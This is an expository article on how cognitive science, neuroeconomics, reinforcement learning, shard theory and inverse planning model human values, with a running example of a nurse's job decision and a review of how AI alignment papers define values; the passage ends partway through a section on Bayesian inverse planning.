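# Modelling human values with cognitive science and computation

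## What a theory of human values has to explain

A person's values are the things that person treats as important and uses to judge and choose, such as honesty, family, success or religious faith. Researchers in several fields have tried to define values precisely enough to measure them, predict behaviour from them or write them into a computer program. Neuroscientists look for quantities in the brain. Psychologists study answers to questionnaires or infer the goals that would explain people's behaviour, and some computer scientists build structures that a machine can reason over. Some researchers only want to understand the mind, while others want AI systems to act on human values. Their proposals are hard to compare, partly because "value" means different things in different fields.

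### One choice and four meanings of "value"

A hospital in a distant city offers a nurse a better job, with more pay and a ward to run. Her father is eighty-three and lives alone, ten minutes from her flat. She thinks about the offer for three weeks and turns it down.

A psychologist would look for lasting priorities behind the decision. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values has shaped much of the survey research, describes values as emotionally charged beliefs about desirable goals. They hold across situations, people use them as standards for judging actions and other people, and each person ranks them by importance. People mostly don't notice their values influencing everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another, as seems to have happened during the nurse's three weeks. On this account, her answer depends on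 how much achievement matters to her relative to care for the people close to her, so the strength of either value alone would not predict it.

Oyserman (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Values, Psychology of*, treats a value as the general rationale for more specific goals. Caring for one's family is a value, and having dinner with one's father every Sunday is a goal it supports. Two societies can both value achievement and still disagree about what to achieve and when. Oyserman also attributes values to groups as well as individuals, as ideals their members share. Even a sincerely held value is unlikely to affect what someone does unless something brings it to mind. A nurse who turned down a job might, with the same values, have accepted it if she had had to answer in the middle of a busy shift.

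Economists start from the decision and leave the reasons aside. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, and the nurse's refusal is evidence that she ranks staying above going. A *utility function* u assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(staying) > u(going) exactly when she prefers to stay. For a plain ranking like this, only the order of the numbers matters. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to uncertain outcomes. They proved that if a person's rankings of gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms, then some utility function exists whose average value is always higher for the gamble the person prefers. One of these axioms says that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

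Economists can therefore model behaviour without knowing its causes. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) acknowledges this strength but argues that it makes preference a poor definition of value. One nurse may stay out of devotion to her father and another because she dreads moving, though their preference is the same. This is a simple case of *underdetermination*, in which the same evidence fits several sets of values.

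Many neuroscientists take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with how an agent can learn from experience which actions pay off. *Reward* is the immediate signal that scores an experience as good or bad. *Learned value* is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state or an action. Cushman (2022), in *Computational Social Psychology*, illustrates reward with a great salad that scores 7: 1 for the arugula, 3 for the sharp vinaigrette and 3 for the candied pecans. When there is only one action to choose, the value Q of an action a is the average of the rewards R of the states s that may follow, each weighted by its probability:

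Q(a) = Σⱼ R(sⱼ) × p(sⱼ | a)

For example, suppose staying gives the nurse a certain reward of 5, while going gives her 10 if her father remains well and −5 if he falls ill with nobody near. If she thinks the chance that he remains well is 0.6, going has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so she stays. If she thinks it is 0.7, the expected reward is 5.5, so she leaves. Her rewards are the same in both cases and only her belief about her father's health differs, so an observer has to know what she believed to infer her values from her choice.

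To value something *intrinsically* is to value it for itself, and to value it *instrumentally* is to value it for what it brings about. Cushman treats rewards as intrinsic and "value" as instrumental, since an action has value only as far as it leads to reward. Ordinary speech nearly reverses this, because someone's "values" usually means the things that person cares about for their own sake. Sotala distinguishes the two by whether the thing keeps its appeal once the original source of reward has gone. By this test, the nurse values visiting her father intrinsically if she would still visit him when he no longer recognised her.

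In some experiments, people can pay money to be fair or to take revenge. They act anonymously and with a partner they will never meet again, so their choice can't bring later rewards or retaliation. People who pay anyway seem to want the fairness or the revenge for itself. Cushman points out that they may instead be following a habit or a social script without weighing their options. Brain recordings help to answer this objection, because decisions about fairness and punishment involve the same circuits as other value-based decisions.

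A philosopher could accept all these descriptions and still ask whether the nurse chose well. That is a *normative* question, about how people ought to value things, rather than a *descriptive* one about how they do. Here, *valuable* means worth valuing, whether or not anyone does value it. Philosophers also disagree about how many kinds of thing are ultimately good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the most fundamental distinctions that philosophers draw about values. Monists hold that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything else, so a career and a father's company differ in value only by how much of it they yield. Pluralists hold that several things, such as love and knowledge, are good in themselves, so the nurse may have lost one good by staying that no amount of another makes up for.

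### What makes an account computational

Most of the proposals for capturing values formally borrow ideas from computing. Such accounts usually aim for clarity rather than exact prediction. Describing a particular strategy in a particular game, for example, avoids the ambiguity of the word "cooperation", which different readers understand differently. Cushman concedes that minds are so much more complex than the models that researchers rarely take the models' precise numbers seriously.

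The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard description of a full computational explanation in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982). He distinguishes three levels and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr calls computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Addition is provably the only operation that meets these conditions.

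The middle level covers the representation, which is the symbols that stand for the numbers, and the algorithm, which is the steps that turn inputs into an output. A cash register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the steps. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same steps as an electronic register, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that never loses at tic-tac-toe and uses the usual computer method.

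The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an explanation can succeed at one level and leave the others unexplained. Marr thought the top level mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers, without aerodynamics.

At the top level, the nurse's problem might be to pick the action with the highest expected long-run reward. At the middle level, there are at least two candidate procedures for doing this. She could imagine the consequences of each action step by step and add up the rewards, or she could consult a stored impression of how well similar choices have turned out. The bottom level would be the activity of cells in regions such as the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

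A theory of values is most open to challenge at the top level. In Marr's example, a few conditions that no shopper would dispute were together enough to determine the answer. The nearest equivalent for choice is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in experiments that people violate them. A theorist can keep the axioms as describing an ideal agent's solution to the problem, which people approximate badly, or conclude that people were never solving that problem. Records of inconsistent choices do not settle which interpretation is right, and much of the disagreement about formal models of value depends on this question.

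Marr also complained that AI researchers had for far too long mistaken programs that performed a task for theories of that task. Likewise, a program that produces plausible verdicts on moral questions may leave unclear what values are or why those verdicts follow from them.

### A checklist for proposals

Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, listed what a definition of values should achieve before offering one. Daniel Dewey had earlier proposed an AI that would act on a weighted average of many candidate utility functions, but his proposal included no test for whether a candidate was correct. Sotala wrote the list in response to this gap, limiting it to the values of a single person and leaving aside how to combine the values of many.

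Sotala then applied the criteria to the only relevant proposal he knew of, a 2015 paper by Sezener. It models a human as an agent that maximises a sum of rewards. A learning machine looks for the program that most probably generates those rewards, given the human's whole history of actions and observations. The search starts from the assumption that simpler programs are more probable.

| Criterion | What the model has to do | Sotala's verdict on Sezener's proposal |
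|---|---|---|
| Useful for AI safety engineering | Let an AI check its model of someone's values, and let engineers judge a design | Useful if correct, but the equation is incomputable and needs approximations |
| Psychologically realistic | Fit what is known about people and make no false predictions about them | Apparently oversimplified: one reward process, where evidence suggests several |
| Testable | Make predictions specific enough to fail | Too general so far |
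| Functional | Explain how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate it | Weak, because the reward function is a black box |
| Integrated with existing theories | Fit with psychology, neuroscience, economics and related fields | Possible in principle, but absent |
| Room for inner conflict | Represent people at odds with themselves | Apparently none: the agent always pursues one total |
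| Room for change | Follow and predict shifts in a person's values | None: the reward function stays fixed |
| Extends to new situations | Apply old values to cases they never covered | No obvious way |

Sotala's examples show why the last three are hard for any model built on choices alone. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In one test of self-control, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receives the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from this behaviour would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

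The example for new situations comes from law. American landowners traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses that the change seemed acceptable because it took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. A model that recorded only that landowners prefer unlimited ownership upwards, and not why, could not have produced that compromise.

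The criteria are sensible, but they are hard to satisfy together. A model with enough room for conflict and change can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, and then it predicts nothing. Sotala (2016) proposes that values are mental concepts to which past rewards have attached feelings. Sotala assesses this proposal against a revised list, which adds that a model must account for individual variation and for every kind of value a person might hold. The paper has a version of the same problem with testability, since Sotala acknowledges that the framework is still too unspecific to make new predictions. The usefulness criterion matters only to people building AI, and a neuroscientist can ignore it. None of the criteria covers whether the things a person values are worth valuing, so a proposal could meet them all without answering that normative question.

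### How AI researchers use the word

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with human values. Smart and colleagues read 94 alignment papers to see how carefully they treated the concept of values. They reported that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90% treated them as measurable. Only 9% based values on principles.

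How Smart and colleagues gathered the papers affects how to read these figures. They began with four highly cited works on training AI models from human preferences or feedback, a method in which people typically compare two outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they pick. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those works, sorted them by citation count, and dropped the ones that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Papers that build on preference training will naturally discuss preferences, so the 82% describes that line of research and probably overstates the habit in the field at large. They make a similar concession about their finding that 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, which they call unsurprising because maximisation is built into the training method. The 79% is less open to this objection, because a paper can cite those four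 works and still define values, and the screening should have favoured papers that covered the subject in depth.

A different weakness of the survey by Smart and colleagues is that the two annotators who scored each paper often disagreed. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but they would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers. Agreement was better on whether values are measurable (89%) and on preferences versus principles (86%). It was only 54% on monism versus pluralism and 51% on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for the individual questions average about 70%. They do say that they don't claim the survey is objective.

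A second review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), also found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, though it gives no percentages. The reviewers searched a general database of academic literature, added papers from the bibliographies, and analysed 172 papers, 85 of them in full. Because they searched differently, the blurring is less likely to be only a product of the four starting papers in the other study. Their search stopped in November 2023, before much of the recent work on language models, and one person did all the coding.

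McKinlay and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish values, goals and preferences. Values are the most general and abstract. They become goals in a particular context. Preferences are priorities among options, and they depend on both values and goals. The nurse values her family, has the goal of seeing her father every week, and prefers a job within an hour of his house. Philosophers also object to equating values with preferences, for reasons that go well beyond vocabulary.

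Most of the papers in this second review did have a theory of values, which they took from Schwartz. McKinlay and colleagues attribute this to the evidence behind the theory and to its structure, which is easy to implement on a computer. They add that alignment research has still not explored other accounts of values enough, and that designers should ask whether Schwartz's model suits the system they are building.

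## Values as quantities the brain learns and computes

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, treats value as a physical quantity in the brain. Its leading hypothesis is that an animal choosing between apple juice and grape juice computes a number for each, in the firing of particular nerve cells, and takes the juice with the larger number. People would choose between jobs in the same way, but with more factors to add up. Experiments support the hypothesis well for choices between juices or snacks. Several theorists have extended it to lasting values such as friendship and honesty, on much weaker evidence. Some neuroscientists doubt that brains usually choose by computing such numbers.

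### A common scale for unlike goods

Accounts of subjective value usually begin with Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 tried to explain why people will pay only a little to play a game with infinite average winnings. In modern terms, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. This happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/2ⁿ = 50 cents to the average winnings. Since n has no maximum, the average is infinite. Yet people will not pay even $10 to play, as Hayden and Niv note in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). Bernoulli proposed that money's value to a person grows more slowly than the amount. If it grows as the logarithm of the amount, a player with no other money should value the game the same as a sure $2.

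Economists who use such functions mostly make no claim about the brain. Milton Friedman compared the chooser to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if calculating the geometry but need not know any geometry. Neuroeconomists do make a claim about the brain. Their *common currency* hypothesis is that it compares different kinds of goods by putting them on a single numerical scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded from a meta-analysis that the brain represents this scale mainly in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

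The most detailed evidence comes from single cells in monkeys. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, tracked subjective value as monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain that any measure of subjective value needs a trade-off of this kind. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of juice A to two drops of juice B, but prefers four drops of B to one of A. If it chooses each option equally often when offered one drop of A or three of B, then one drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey.

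Real choices are noisy, so researchers fit a curve to them. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, use this formula, with a further term for the order in which the juices appear:

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The monkey is indifferent when the ratio of B to A equals ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁), and a₁ sets the steepness of the curve. With a₀ = −4.4 and a₁ = 4, for example, ρ is 3. The monkey picks B about 5% of the time when the offer is two drops of B to one of A, and about 87% of the time at four to one. Halving a₀ and a₁ leaves the monkey's exchange rate between the juices at 3 but flattens the curve, so its choices are more erratic and the percentages become 21% and 72%.

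The cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded fell into three groups. *Offer value* cells tracked the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chose it. *Chosen value* cells tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and *taste* cells tracked which juice it chose, regardless of the amount. These variables explained the recordings better than alternatives such as the sum or difference of the two values. The cells' firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so the cells seemed to track goods rather than the movements that obtain them.

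Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review later studies in which orbitofrontal firing reflected delay, probability and physical effort as well as the type and amount of juice. In one of them, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' firing followed the exchange rate implied by the monkeys' choices. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate neurons in the same animals while varying the effort needed to get the juice. Only the orbitofrontal neurons combined juice and effort into a single offer value.

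Imaging studies in humans have found value-related activity when people trade off money against food, money against delay, and, in hypothetical moral choices, the number of lives at risk against the chance of saving them. The review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much people will pay for foods in an auction. This activity often lies nearer the midline than the cells that researchers record in monkeys, and the two regions have few direct connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say the reason for the mismatch is unclear, but it may be due to differences between the species, the monkeys' long training, or poor scanner signals in the central orbitofrontal cortex.

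### How reward becomes learned value

A monkey that knows what juice is worth still has to learn which actions lead to it. The simplest rule in reinforcement learning keeps an estimate for each action and corrects it by a fraction of its error:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Q is the current estimate, R is the reward that followed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. In an example from Cushman (2013), an action with an estimate of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the estimate rises to 1.5, which makes α about 0.29. The learner doesn't need to remember earlier outcomes, and recent rewards count for more than old ones.

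This rule fails when the reward comes long after the choice that earned it. *Temporal-difference learning* gets round the delay by treating the learned value of the next step as if it were itself a reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent takes action a in situation s and arrives in situation s′. The max term is the learned value of the best action available in s′. γ is at most 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Cushman illustrates the method with an agent that crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. Suppose that reaching the goal brings a reward of 10, α is 0.5, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at 0. The agent takes the same route through the last three squares in each round.

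| After round | Move from third-last square | Move from second-last square | Move from last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |

In round 1 only the final move earns a reward, so its value rises by 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. In round 2 the move before it leads to a square whose best action is now worth 5, so it gains 0.5 × (0 + 5 − 0) = 2.5. By round 3 the final move is worth 7.5, so the move before it gains another 0.5 × (0 + 7.5 − 2.5) = 2.5. The move from the third-last square also gains 0.5 × (0 + 2.5 − 0) = 1.25, because value spreads back one step per round. Cushman's grid also subtracts a small amount for every square short of the goal, which favours the shortest route. If that amount is 1, the values of the three moves eventually settle at 8, 9 and 10, with the final move worth 10.

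Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much as this rule predicts. In early experiments, monkeys saw a visual cue and then received juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead. When researchers added an earlier cue, the response moved to that one. Brain scans show similar signals in humans, and studies of social rewards, such as approval for giving to charity, found patterns similar to those for money or juice.

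The economic worth of a good such as juice is what a monkey would give up for it, in water or effort for example. This differs from both reward and learned value. Hayden and Niv treat economic worth as a property of a single item, which makes it closer to R in the formula than to Q. Dopamine recordings are therefore evidence for learned value, but they do not establish that orbitofrontal neurons represent the economic worth of goods. The two ideas are linked, because adding juice, money and effort into one total seems to require a common scale. Hayden and Niv grant this, but point out that the scale need not obey the economists' consistency rules.

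### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

The agent in the grid learns a high number for moving east from a given square but keeps no record of where the move leads. Computer scientists call this *model-free* learning. A *model-based* learner instead stores a map of which actions lead where, and searches it for the sequence with the highest total reward. The search allows flexible, far-sighted choices but quickly becomes unmanageable as the options multiply. In Cushman's example, people can reason their way to the best mortgage, because mortgages differ in only a few numbers, but not to the best house.

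Experiments with rats can distinguish model-free from model-based learning. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it elsewhere until it loses interest in food, and puts it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, as a model-free learner would, because the value it learned for pressing hasn't changed. Under other conditions it doesn't press, which suggests that it expects pressing to bring food and no longer wants food. Rats therefore seem to have both kinds of learning, and so do people.

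Cushman proposes that moral judgement draws on both a process that attaches value to actions, such as hitting, and one that attaches value to expected outcomes, such as a broken nose. Cushman objects to explaining moral conflict as a struggle between emotion and reason, as psychologists often had, because each side of the conflict needs both emotion and reason. Knowing that five deaths are more than one doesn't move anyone to act unless five also feel worse, and a feeling against pushing someone has to start from recognising a push.

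In the trolley cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. Few approve of pushing someone in front of it to stop it, though this also kills one person to save five. A model-based process that gives most weight to lives favours saving the five in both cases. A model-free process doesn't use the number of lives at stake. It relies on past experience, in which pushing people led to tears and punishment but flipping switches usually did no harm, so the two processes conflict only over the push.

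Experiments on pretend harm give this account its most direct support. Participants hit a plastic doll against a table or fired a fake gun at the experimenter, knowing nobody would be hurt. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same or made similar harmless movements. A reaction to imagined injury should have appeared in the watchers too. In other studies, participants rated how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife and about seeing a footballer break a leg. Dislike of the harmless stabbing strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tests were two years apart, whereas dislike of seeing the broken leg predicted it weakly or not at all.

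Cushman extends the model to explain why people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Pushing someone in front of the trolley requires the intermediate goal "harm a person", while flipping the switch requires only "divert the trolley". If the brain treats choosing a goal as a kind of action, choosing to harm someone will have acquired a negative value from past experience. Cushman makes a similar argument about omissions. Model-free learning attaches values mostly to actions and rarely to doing nothing, so withholding an antidote would trigger less aversion than giving poison. Consistent with this, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in brain areas for deliberate control, but there was no such relationship for harmful actions.

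Ayars (2016) raises three objections. First, people learn to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot stove, without judging them wrong, so moral judgement must need more than model-free learning. Second, little evidence supports a central prediction, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently when everything else is equal. Third, the explanation of why intentions matter depends on unsupported assumptions. Cushman's response to a related difficulty makes the second objection harder to answer. Hardly any of the participants who recoiled from the fake gun had ever shot anyone, so he allows that films and verbal instruction can also train the model-free system. Almost everyone has seen or been told about almost every kind of harm, which leaves few cases where the prediction could fail.

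### From single goods to lasting values

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed an account of how rewards like juice lead to the values that people live by. According to their *shard theory*, values are influences on a person's decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives friendship as an example. When someone tells a joke and their friend smiles, the smile activates the joke-teller's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell the joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which pushes the person towards spending time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

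Shards can conflict. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, in which a shard formed around juice favours plans that lead to juice and other shards favour other plans. The nurse who turned down the distant job might have one shard from years of praise at work and another from years of Sunday dinners with her father. A phone call from him on the evening she decided could then have been enough to make her decline.

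Pope and Turner argue that genes cannot specify most values directly. The genome cannot specify in advance where the concept of death will form in a particular brain, so no inherited circuit could detect thoughts about death and attach fear to them. Genes can supply simple rewards and a general ability to learn, but people have to learn most values from experience. When Pope discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP in 2023, the host introduced it as a view of AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

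The evidence for shard theory is mostly indirect. Bidding resembles how neuroscientists think lampreys select actions. Regions of the lamprey's brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum releases whichever has the strongest signal. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning. The post also argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, someone who discovers that a friend has been lying for years may feel differently about the friend in every setting at once, without a new reward or punishment in each.

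Genetics poses another difficulty for shard theory. Twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable, which is surprising if genes supply little more than crude rewards. Its defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution is very unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome. Genes might influence political attitudes indirectly, by affecting how different brain regions learn or how their first connections form. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Pope and Turner gave no equations for predicting a choice and did not specify how many neurons make up a shard. By Sotala's criteria, their theory does well on inner conflict and change but poorly on testability.

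Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, drew on shard theory in 2023 but gave a much larger role to language and culture. On this account, people first acquire most values as concepts. The cortex learns to predict what a person sees and hears, including a lot of talk about who behaved well or badly, and it forms a concept of honesty much as a language model does. Rewards then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to neighbouring concepts. Millidge uses this to explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues are correlated. People hear the positions together so often that approval of one spreads to the others.

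Basic needs still produce strong rewards, so a hungry person mostly looks for food. In a comfortable life, strong rewards are rarer, and Millidge thinks people then plan largely by asking what they *should* do, which their culture has mostly taught them already.

Millidge denies that people maximise a utility function, because they often don't know what they want, act against values they profess, and can change those values after a conversation or a book. The brain also seems to have nowhere to store a fixed function, since learning alters every part of it. Not knowing what one wants is weak evidence against a utility function, because people could follow one without being able to report it. Inconsistent choices of the kind that Tversky and Kahneman recorded are better evidence, because they violate the axioms that guarantee such a function exists. Millidge describes the positive account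 as speculative and says it goes well beyond what the science has established. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish it from a simpler model in which culture changes what people find rewarding.

### Whether the brain needs values to choose

Shard theory and Millidge's account both borrow the idea that brains learn and store values, but Hayden and Niv question how far this holds even for juice. They doubt value in the sense of a good's economic worth, a number that belongs to each option by itself and can be compared across all kinds of goods. They argue that the brain does not normally represent such numbers or use them to choose. A similar doubt had appeared by 2006, when *Multi-stage mental process for economic choice in capuchins*, by Padoa-Schioppa, Jandolo and Visalberghi, described a leading view in economics and biology on which animals simply learn to associate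 stimuli with responses. On that view, observers would work out the values afterwards.

Simple rules can produce sensible choices without any values. Someone who uses the *priority heuristic* compares the options on one dimension and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. Suppose a flat-hunter takes the cheaper of two flats if the rents differ by more than $100 and the larger one if they don't. Flat A has 50 square metres for $1,000, flat B has 60 for $1,080, and flat C has 70 for $1,160. The flat-hunter prefers B to A and C to B, because each is larger at a similar rent, but prefers A to C, because C costs $160 more. Giving each flat a single value couldn't reproduce these preferences, since A's value would have to be both lower and higher than C's. According to Hayden and Niv, the priority heuristic explains several well-known oddities in how people choose between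 gambles, including some cycles like this one. Laboratory studies also suggest that people compare all the options on one attribute at a time, instead of evaluating each option in full before turning to the next.

If this is how people choose, the value signals in the brain need another explanation. Hayden and Niv point out that these signals only correlate with value. A valuable option also attracts attention, causes arousal and makes movements more vigorous, and all of these affect the same brain areas. A swarm of bees choosing a nest site shows how such a correlation could arise. Sites differ in about 20 attributes, but each scout samples only three or four of these attributes, and does so inaccurately. Her signal to the swarm still correlates weakly with the site's quality, even though no bee has calculated that quality.

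Some recordings also seem to reflect comparisons between options rather than the value of each one. In an early study, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to an option when a better one was available and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues found that many neurons encoded the difference in value between two options once the second had appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). If the brain compares values, it should represent each one somewhere before the comparison. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Cells that encode value on a common scale should respond the same way to two unfamiliar offers of 0.1 ml of juice together as to a single offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

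Even if a neuron's activity correlated perfectly with value, researchers couldn't tell whether it encoded value or preference, because they infer value from preference. They need cases where the two differ. Some training procedures, such as directing attention to one of the goods, change what people choose without changing what the goods are worth. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and other value areas changes along with the choices. If the training also counted as changing subjective value, any choice would reveal a value and the concept would explain nothing. Some psychologists believe that people construct preferences at the moment of choosing, which would make a stored value unnecessary.

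Hayden and Niv propose that brains often learn directly what to do. In a common design called *actor-critic*, a critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and an actor learns tendencies to act. An action becomes more likely if its result is better than the critic predicted and less likely if it is worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of strength 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

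In an experiment that Hayden and Niv cite in support, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. Later they chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. They tended to pick the punishing option, which had been the better one in its original pair. Someone who had learned each option's value separately should have picked the rewarding option. But a learner who scored each outcome against the average for its pair would make the same mistake, so the result is evidence against values on a single absolute scale, but not against all learned values.

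Defenders have two replies to the charge that the neurons encode relative preferences. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that a cell for apple juice responds in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. They explain the early findings by *range adaptation*, in which a cell uses its limited range of firing rates to cover whatever range of values is on offer. This could have caused errors, since the same firing rate would stand for different values at different times. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences did not change when the range of offers did, so the brain apparently corrects for the adaptation. Hayden and Niv had considered range adaptation and thought a code for relative preference was the simpler explanation.

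Studies that damage or disrupt the area test more directly whether it contributes to choice. After lesions to the central orbitofrontal cortex, animals no longer adjust their choices properly when they have eaten their fill of one food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study in which patients with orbitofrontal damage chose in cycles, like the flat-hunter, more often than healthy people did. The same review reports that basic food preferences survived the lesions, which is some evidence against its claim that the area's primary function is to compute subjective value. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, temporarily switched off a corresponding area in mice. The animals' exchange rates between juices became erratic and their choices more variable. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice had fallen back on habits such as licking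 on the same side or repeating their last choice.

Ballesta and colleagues tested whether the orbitofrontal cortex also compares values. In earlier work, they had passed electric currents of 25 microamps or more through the area while monkeys considered two juices in turn. The currents biased the monkeys' choices, and the bias depended on the range of amounts on offer. Range adaptation would explain this, because the same extra firing represents more value in a cell that covers a wider range. In the 2022 study they used only 5 to 15 microamps, too little to affect neighbouring areas. Current during the first offer (49 sessions) had little effect. Current during the second offer (42 sessions), when the monkey could first compare the two, made choices more erratic but left the exchange rate between the juices unchanged, as in the flatter curve with ρ still at 3. The monkeys did not make more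 errors, respond more slowly or fall back on habits.

These results are hard to explain if orbitofrontal activity merely accompanies choice. They don't rule out Hayden and Niv's hypothesis, because disrupting a circuit that compared relative preferences could also make choices erratic. The earlier, range-dependent bias is better evidence for separate offer values. Ballesta and colleagues add that no causal evidence supports any of the rival accounts, including those without any explicit comparison of values.

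Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. A person offered an orange or a car knows at once which to take, depending on whether they are thirsty or have somewhere to go. The monkeys chose between two similar goods in changing amounts, about 400 times a session, and calculating an exchange rate is most useful in that situation. The nurse's choice differs from theirs because a promotion and her father's company meet different needs, and some philosophers deny that any exchange rate between such things exists. She also makes the choice only once, so nobody could fit a curve to her decisions.

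## Values as goals inferred from what people do

The nurse turned down the job only once, but her friends could still infer a priority that explains her refusal, because they know that her father lives alone nearby and that most people accept better jobs. *Inverse planning* turns this reasoning into a calculation, working backwards from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs that best explain them. It is not a theory of where the brain stores those goals. Computer scientists use a closely related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down. Both methods predict behaviour well in some settings, but it is much less certain that they find a person's values, because very different values can produce the same behaviour.

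### Working backwards from an action

Inverse planning starts with a forward model, which gives the probability of each action for a person with a given goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a model in which every step costs something until the agent reaches its goal, so short routes are better than long ones. The agent usually takes the best step but sometimes doesn't:

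P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose the expected cost of reaching the goal is 4 with one action and 6 with another. The agent picks the lower-cost action 88% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 2. With β = 0 it chooses at random.

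The observer also needs a prior, which is how probable each goal seemed before the person did anything. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

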